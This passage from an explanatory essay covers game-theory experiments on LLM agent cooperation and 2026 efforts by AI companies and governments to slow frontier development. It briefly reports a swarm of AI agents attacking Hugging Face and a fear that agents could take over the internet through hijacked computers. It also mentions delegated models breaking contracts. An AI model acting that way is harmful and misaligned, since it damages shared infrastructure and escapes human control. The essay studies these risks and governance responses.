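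#### Who controls the centre

A central authority can also use its power for its own ends. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 3 if all pace and 1 if all race. Suppose an authority can make everyone pace, but a takeover by whoever controls it would leave each developer with −10. Setting it up is worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent. A 2 per cent chance each year exceeds that threshold over twenty years, when the total chance is about 33 per cent.

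AI may increase this danger by replacing people who could refuse an order. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is only 11 per cent. An obedient AI that did the work of all ten would remove that check. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power. In their model, managers who hand over their cafés also lose their outside option, which is one reason the members might be unable to resist.

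The members could divide control of the authority among themselves. Suppose five states each hold a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to abuse it. If any order needs three keys, the chance that at least three states are willing to abuse them is 0.9 per cent. If each state has an 80 per cent chance of approving a good order, the order passes 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all five had to agree. These figures assume that the states judge independently, which they might not do if the same AI model advised all five.

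## Experiments on whether more capable agents cooperate

The members of a group, and any authority above them, may soon leave many decisions to AI agents. How those agents treat one another would then affect whether the group can share a resource or keep to a limit. Researchers have begun to test whether more capable agents cooperate more, mostly by having language models play the games described earlier. "More capable" can mean a larger model, a newer one, or one that reasons step by step before answering, and these changes don't all have the same effect on cooperation.

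### Seven small models and one resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve only *C* of them at a time, such as a few charging points for electric cars. In each round, every agent either requested access or held back. If at most *C* agents requested access, they each scored 1 and the others lost 1. If more than *C* did, the system overloaded, so those who had requested access lost 1 and the others scored 1. The agents didn't know *C* or how many other agents there were.

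They ran on six small models, including GPT-2, with between 124 and 410 million parameters. Each model saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. The agent then followed that forecast or went against it, depending on its disposition. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication, where *N* is the number of agents:

| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin tosses, with the chance of a request set to *C*/*N* |
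| 2 | Identical models that adjust their dispositions as they play |
| 3 | Different models with fixed dispositions |
| 4 | Different models that adjust their dispositions |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also sense one another and form groups |

Level 1 overloaded the system least when *C* was 3 or less, and levels 4 and 5 did best when it was 4 or more. Johnson concludes that sophistication usually hurts when *C*/*N* is below about 0.5 and helps when it is above. He attributes this change to the size of the groups that form at level 5, typically two opposed groups of three and one agent on its own. If all three agents in a group make a request, they fit within a capacity of four but exceed a capacity of two.

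The comparison is unequal, however, because the coins at level 1 are set to the ratio *C*/*N*, which the agents at the other levels don't have. When every agent makes requests at that rate, average demand equals capacity. The table shows how often seven independent agents would overload the system if they knew the ratio and how often they would if they tossed a fair coin.

| Capacity *C* | Requests at the rate *C*/*N* | Fair coin |
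|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin does worse up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 upwards, and Johnson's results cross over at the same point. The crossover therefore doesn't require language models, learning or groups. It appears whenever one population tries to match its requests to the capacity and another makes three or four requests regardless. Johnson reports that average demand at level 5 stays around three or four, so overload is low at high capacity partly because places go unused. His advice that a city with seven cars and two charging points should run "identical cheap firmware" works only if somebody programs the ratio of charging points to cars into it.

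The results look most alarming at *C* = 1, where the system at level 5 overloaded 91.5 per cent of the time. An agent wins if it holds back during an overload, and the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of the time, mostly in this way rather than by capturing the resource at everyone else's expense. Only 8.5 per cent of rounds had no overload, so holding back accounts for at least 76 of those 84 percentage points. An agent that never asked for the resource would have won every overloaded round.

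Comparing levels 4 and 5 is fairer, because neither has the ratio. Letting agents form groups cut overload by about 12 percentage points at a capacity of 2, but raised it when capacity was plentiful. This finding is only about grouping, since none of the five levels makes the underlying models more capable.

### The same game with larger models

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compared larger and smaller models from the same three companies. With four agents and a capacity of two, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and the smaller models did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, the expected rate would be 31 per cent. The agents knew both the capacity and the number of players, so a lack of that information does not explain why they did worse than chance.

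But tossing a coin doesn't maximise an agent's score, which is what Mori and Johnson told the agents to do. If the other three agents toss coins, an agent wins half the time by making a request and one time in eight by holding back, so each does better by making requests more often. In the equilibrium where all four make requests equally often, each does so 65 per cent of the time and the system overloads 57 per cent of the time. The smaller models came close to that figure. The larger ones went well above it and would have scored higher by holding back more often.

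Mori and Johnson varied several things at once across 43 runs, so it is uncertain whether size caused this gap. They warn that differences in the agents' assigned personalities may explain part of it. Personality clearly mattered. When three large models used a system with a capacity of one, they overloaded it 25 per cent of the time if all were told to be cautious and 89 per cent of the time if all were told to be optimistic.

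Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a cluster of 42 agents. On average, agents in that cluster added to an overload in only 21 per cent of rounds. But if those runs overloaded 72.5 per cent of the time, with at least three of the four agents asking each time, the 20 agents would have added to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds on average. That is too high for the cluster's average to be right. Either the two figures describe different runs or one of them is wrong.

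### Contributing and punishing

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 of each token it contributed, so it could gain by free riding.

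Before contributing, each agent also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. A reward cost the giver 1 token and added 1 to the recipient's total, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from the recipient. An agent got 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed, counting 20 further tokens set aside for the reward and punishment stage.

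| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The four models without step-by-step reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens, and the reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. People in the 2006 experiment on which the game is based contributed 18.3. In the explanations that copies of o1-mini generated, a common reason for giving nothing was that it would maximise their own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may impair it.

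The results for o3-mini complicate that conclusion, because it contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, though it also earned less. At the high setting, its contributions alone would have given each agent 47.5 tokens a round, but the agents lost more than 10 of those by punishing one another, which was more than they lost to free riding. However, that setting and o1-preview had only one run each, while the others had five.

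All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of reasoning from the effects of OpenAI's training. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, contributed more than any of them, which somewhat supports the paper's interpretation. People used punishments more often than rewards, and every model did the reverse.

### Newer models

Tests of more recent models have mostly used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. The older group of models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated 58.5 per cent of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 33.4 per cent of the time with those who had a bad one. They also responded to pictures of the partner's facial expression.

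The newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied more narrowly on the partner's reputation and actual play. They also cooperated almost every time in a game where cooperating is always the better choice, more reliably than the older models. That suggests the newer models understand the games better. Some kept cooperating in the last round while others defected, so they aren't uniformly selfish.

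In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that they differed little in their skill at coordination and strategic reasoning. But their rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

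Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent between versions 2.0 and 3 of Google's Flash models. Within a generation, larger models tended to cooperate more. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's larger models about 70 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for its small ones.

The closest thing to a direct test of reasoning in Affonso's data is the comparison between Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without it. The model cooperated 26.5 per cent of the time with reasoning and 28.5 per cent without, so reasoning made hardly any difference.

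Models that behaved similarly in earlier rounds differed in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. An owner might prefer either kind of agent. One that cooperates to the end is a more reliable partner, but a rival that can predict this can defect in the last round and score 5 points instead of 3.

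### Games told as dangerous situations

All the games so far had abstract payoffs or everyday settings. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios about risks from AI, each built on one of the standard games. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast rejected them.

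The same model played both sides, and Cobben and colleagues measured how often the result gave the two sides the highest total payoff.

| Game | Best joint result |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% |
| Coordination where the sides prefer different options | 47% |
| Stag hunt | 57% |
| Chicken | 77% |
| Pure coordination | 80% |

Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's capability and its score. The average across all scenarios was 61 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 87 per cent and Qwen3 30B scoring 33. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 72 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 63. The larger model did better among the Llama models but worse among the Qwen3 models.

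The way the games were presented substantially changed the results. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, good outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. In pure coordination games, shuffling the order of the options cut success by 10.5 percentage points, which shows that some of the success came from models choosing whichever option was listed first.

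Cobben and colleagues also added a description of an institution to the prompt. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side raised the rate of good outcomes by 31 points. Contracts raised it by only 3 points, though they did best in *CoopEval*, where software enforced the terms. In the game of chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6 per cent to 38 per cent and messages raised it to 26 per cent, because a model often drove straight on once it read that the other side would swerve.

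GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and decided which were good enough to keep. People checked a sample of only 30, though they mostly agreed about which game each one described. Each scenario allows only one choice, so a model can't learn whether its rival will show restraint.

### Companies in a race

A repeated game about AI development allows a comparison with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, and each participant ran a company. In every round, a company developed either safely, which moved it 1 step forward, or unsafely, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned it more immediately. The race ended at a random time after at least five rounds, and the company in front won 100.

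A winner that had made only unsafe choices had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance, depending on the version, of losing everything it had earned. The chance was proportionally lower if it had made fewer unsafe choices, and the loser faced no such risk. The table shows what a company can expect to earn if both companies stick to one choice for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
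|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe development is better for each company and slightly better for both together, so there is no collective action problem between them. At 60 and 90 per cent, a company does best to match its rival, as in a stag hunt. Choosing "unsafe" development therefore isn't always a failure to cooperate.

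People were more likely to choose unsafe development after the other company had done so or when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. Their willingness to gamble in an earlier task hardly predicted how they would race.

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven models on the same two-company game. The percentages below cover the first five rounds and combine the three levels of risk.

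| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. This is close to the best joint policy in the payoff table. GPT-5 Nano was cautious at every risk level. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose unsafe development about 70 per cent of the time even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

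The study found that people's patterns of play varied much more than those of any single model. This is partly to be expected, because 60 runs of one model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 people. Still, companies that all relied on the same model would tend to make similar choices.

The study also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The larger models may do much better, but the study didn't give them the same test, so some of their choices could be mistakes.

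#### More than two companies

The versions with three, four and five companies had no human players and used only two small models, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.4 Nano. GPT-5 Nano made unsafe choices 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 Nano were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate of unsafe choices rose steadily as companies were added.

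This is weak evidence against the theoretical race models in which more competitors mean more danger, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoff rule changed with the number of companies. The effect of position is also hard to measure. When GPT-5 Nano had no assigned personality, it chose unsafe development more often in last place than in the lead, as people did. When the prompt described its executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, perhaps only because companies that had already taken risks were more likely to be in front.

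### Capability, training and instructions

GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash took part in three of these studies, and neither was consistently the more cooperative.

| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's repeated prisoner's dilemma | Good outcomes in the dangerous prisoner's dilemmas | Safe choices in the two-company race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% | 27% |

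The model that cooperated least when payoffs were abstract was the more careful of the two when the setting involved danger. A single cooperation score would therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves as a company's delegate.

Instructions can change a model's behaviour more than any difference in capability tested so far. In the race, giving a company's executive the most risk-loving description instead of the most cautious one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The language of the instructions can also matter. In a public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), cooperation usually fell faster over ten rounds when the prompts were in Vietnamese than when they were in English.

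There is no good evidence that capability in itself makes models less cooperative. The results that seem to show this compare models that also differed in their training, their instructions or both. In Affonso's data, switching reasoning on in the same model changes almost nothing. Capability may still matter indirectly, since a model that understands a game better can more effectively pursue whatever aim its training and instructions give it. For example, a capable agent told to maximise its own score will see sooner than a weaker one that the last round is a good time to defect.

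The owner of an AI agent has a good deal of influence over whether it cooperates, and in a prisoner's dilemma the owner has a reason to use that influence selfishly. Suppose two firms each choose between an agent that cooperates and one that defects. If the agents follow their instructions perfectly, the firms face the same dilemma they would face without agents. Making the agents more obedient would not solve it, although agents that refused to defect might.

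### People who act through agents

People may also choose differently when an agent will act for them. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people who programmed a self-driving vehicle to act in a social dilemma chose to cooperate more than people who made the decisions themselves. They suggest that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people give more weight to the wider result.

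*Delegation to Artificial Agents Fosters Prosocial Behaviors in the Collective Risk Dilemma* (2022), which Fernández Domingos also worked on, used a game in which group members must together contribute enough or risk losing what they have left. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when their members delegated to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller when people and agents played in the same group. Delegation may help by acting as a commitment device, because a person who has handed over the decision can't give in to temptation halfway through or stop contributing out of anger at someone else.

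These agents followed fixed rules, whereas the owner of a language model can give it a goal and leave the method open. Owners may then find it easier to benefit from conduct they wouldn't have chosen openly, and Affonso cites research in which delegating to AI made people more dishonest. The broken catering contracts described earlier are a possible example, since those models had only a general goal. Delegation may therefore help most when owners have to specify in advance what their agents will do.

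None of these experiments tests how governments behave. Having a model play a defence minister shows what that model would choose or perhaps advise, but a real minister also has to deal with allies, voters and generals, and can ignore the advice. Participants in the 2022 study wrongly expected artificial agents to contribute less than people, and governments might make the same mistake. In a stag hunt, that mistake alone could stop two sides from cooperating through agents, even if both agents would have honoured the agreement.

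## Attempts by AI companies and governments to slow development together

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have publicly faced the choice of whether to slow down when doing so could lose them money or a strategic lead. Experiments with AI agents can't show what companies and governments will do in that situation. Attempts to slow development multiplied in 2026 and included promises by single companies, a statement by their employees, the use of outside evaluators, an accord at the White House, and talks between the United States and China. Each attempt removed some obstacle, but none set a common limit on how fast the companies may develop AI.

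### Promises by single companies

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes this to each laboratory's doubt that the others would follow.

OpenAI promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). OpenAI decides for itself whether a project qualifies, so it can avoid this commitment by concluding that none does.

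Anthropic had pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company that pledges to pause regardless of its rivals accepts in advance the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt described earlier, which is slowing down while the rival races. Anthropic's retreat from such a pledge is therefore poor evidence of how much it cares about safety, but it does show how easily a company can withdraw a promise that nobody enforces.

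Anthropic offered in June to pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. The offer avoids the risk of stopping alone, but it has no effect until someone can verify a pause and those developers accept the same terms.

### A statement by employees

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July, says that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these technical and political tools, but does not ask for a pause.

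Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The signatories' personal comments show how little they had to agree on to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wanted the world to coordinate to slow it. His colleague Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

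Schulman also gave the best reason to think the statement mattered: it helps create common knowledge. Many people at rival companies may privately want the option to slow down without knowing that the others do. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer needed to be more than two-thirds sure its rival would pace before pacing itself. Seeing a rival's chief scientist on the list should raise that confidence, but only a little, because the signatories gave up little by signing and did not commit their employers to anything.

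A few weeks later, activity at the AI frontier did seem to slow. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He also noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. Any company could therefore have sped up again without breaking its word.

### Evaluators inside the companies

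Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

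His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access and report on whether it keeps its commitments. Bank supervisors already work alongside bank staff in this way. Evaluators address the problem of verification, though they don't slow development themselves.

Huamani and Chan report that Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. He expected progress to remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", and thought the slowdown was worth accepting.

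Anthropic has carried out its part. In October, six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, received company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content.

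SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's risk report and needs approval before it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that companies can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

OpenAI's promise was harder to confirm. Days before METR's access became public, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic had since become more open. Both companies choose their own reviewers. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish their commitments, such audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

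#### What six people can find

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security professionals disagreed about the arrangement. John Strand, who runs a security company, called it the best news of his week. Jacob Krell, of Suzu Labs, objected that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice.

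A small team's chance of catching a violation depends on how many records contain traces of it. Suppose the evaluators read a random tenth of the relevant records. If a violation leaves a trace in only one record, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If it leaves traces in five, the chance is 41 per cent, which is above the level that deterred cheating in the earlier example of two countries. These figures assume the company can't steer the evaluators away from the records with traces.

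In an earlier example of what access can produce, METR published an analysis on 5 November based on about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, and that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

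That finding is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for everyone to slow down. Most of the year it covers came before his essay, so it isn't evidence that the company broke a promise. It does show how much Anthropic would now have to hold back to keep a promise to slow down.

Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Rivals outside the arrangement could use such details without allowing outside review of their own work. The redactions limit what those rivals gain, but they also make the evaluation less convincing.

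### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Evaluators could show each company whether its rivals were slowing development, but an agreement to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal regardless of the reasons for them, such as agreements to limit output. A court could put a joint pause in that category.

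Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how binding the companies' commitments are.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk |
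|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, though one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies formally agree to pause together | High, because a court may condemn it without considering the reasons |

Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties would make a pause hold, but a court would also treat them as proof of an agreement.

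Companies that agree to pause AI development may not be able to defend themselves against antitrust claims by citing safety. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because antitrust law rests on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause that prevents catastrophe. But a company's lawyers also have to consider triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government would prefer that they didn't.

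Even a modest legal risk can stop a deal. In the earlier stag hunt, joint pacing was worth 4 to each developer, and each had to be 67 per cent sure that its rival would pace before doing so itself. If expected legal costs reduce the payoff to 3.5, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. If they reduce it to 3, each developer has to be certain.

Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That seems right for work with evaluators, but a shared limit on the pace of development would require an agreement among competitors, which could raise antitrust concerns.

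Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes the waiver that Amodei wants. He argued that rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Gomez competes with those companies, but his worry is reasonable. A small group can agree more easily, as Olson pointed out, and it can also more easily write rules that suit its members.

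Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance on safety agreements. The two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors. A statute that required developers to stop at certain thresholds would be cleaner, because developers would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

### The White House accord

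On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and that the commitments are voluntary. The companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In under three weeks, six companies had therefore committed to a version of Amodei's first step.

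Most of the work was still to come in December. The administration met the signatories on the 3rd and announced these dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways.
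- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies will also "aim" for an independent committee of the board to meet and review compliance.

These are plans with dates, which is more than the companies had in September, but missing a date breaks no law. A company that hires its own auditor may also choose a lenient one. None of the dates concerns speed, so a company could meet them all and still train its next model as fast as before.

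The accord is consistent with the earlier result that broad agreements tend to require little. It could still do some good, because one company's badly controlled agents can harm everyone, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Better controls at all six signatories would reduce that danger even if nobody slowed down. Developers who haven't signed, including the Chinese ones, would also benefit, without the burden of adopting the controls.

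### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic then slowed part of its own work. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and no incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to improve the capabilities of later ones.

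UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than a hundred other employees are making the same move. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic still released new models in September and November. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

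In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the waiting periods stay in force throughout.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
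|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, but he is talking about how much ground Anthropic would lose to competitors, while Lifland is talking about how much time everyone else would gain. A company could give up much of its lead while barely delaying dangerous AI.

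Amodei expects good conduct to spread through a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. In Olson's terms this is a selective incentive, since only a company that adopts the practice attracts the recruits. Amodei admits that this approach works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers that a bad trade-off because he thinks even the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are far too low.

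Rivals did not visibly wait, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI and Google had both released new models by late November. This broke no agreement, because no company had promised to stop releasing models. OpenAI also published how the perplexity of its models (a measure of how well they predict text) had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same and suggested using it to set the pace of development. A shared measure would make a limit on that pace easier to write, but someone would still have to check the numbers developers reported.

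### From promises to law

By November, Amodei said that only a law could ensure wide compliance. He proposed federal rules on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and the pace of development. The government could block a model's training, its use inside the company or its release. Such a law would bind developers who had not signed any agreement, punish those who disobeyed and remove the antitrust problem.

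Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes about it, because nobody can yet reliably measure a model's risk. He would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Such a limit restrains safe and unsafe research alike, but inspectors can enforce it without judging how dangerous a model is.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. In Washington, Lori Trahan had published a new version of her FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers the risk of AI improving itself. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, while others want it to replace state rules.

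A law would address part of Gomez's objection, because elected legislators would write the rules. It wouldn't address the complaint that small companies find compliance harder to afford, unless the rules applied only to the most powerful models.

### The fear of losing to China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their current large advantage in computing power. Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development partly for this reason. He wants export controls on chips to continue while the United States and China talk.

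The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, Axios reported, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the incident channel. It could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either side to disclose or limit its training runs.

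According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a full slowdown or pause would be the hardest. He thinks each side would give up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, calls the coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world.

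*America First* questions whether the United States needs China's agreement, since Chinese progress may depend on American progress. Suppose the American lead is nine months and the United States stops for a year. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would end up three months ahead. If half of their progress came from following American advances and that half stopped immediately, they would make only six months' progress and still be three months behind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a related argument for starting with domestic rules, because Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on.

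Nobody knows how large that share is, and it could shrink as Chinese developers become more independent. The argument is also stronger for a short delay than for a long one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as competition with China allowed.

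By early December, these were the main steps and their weak points:

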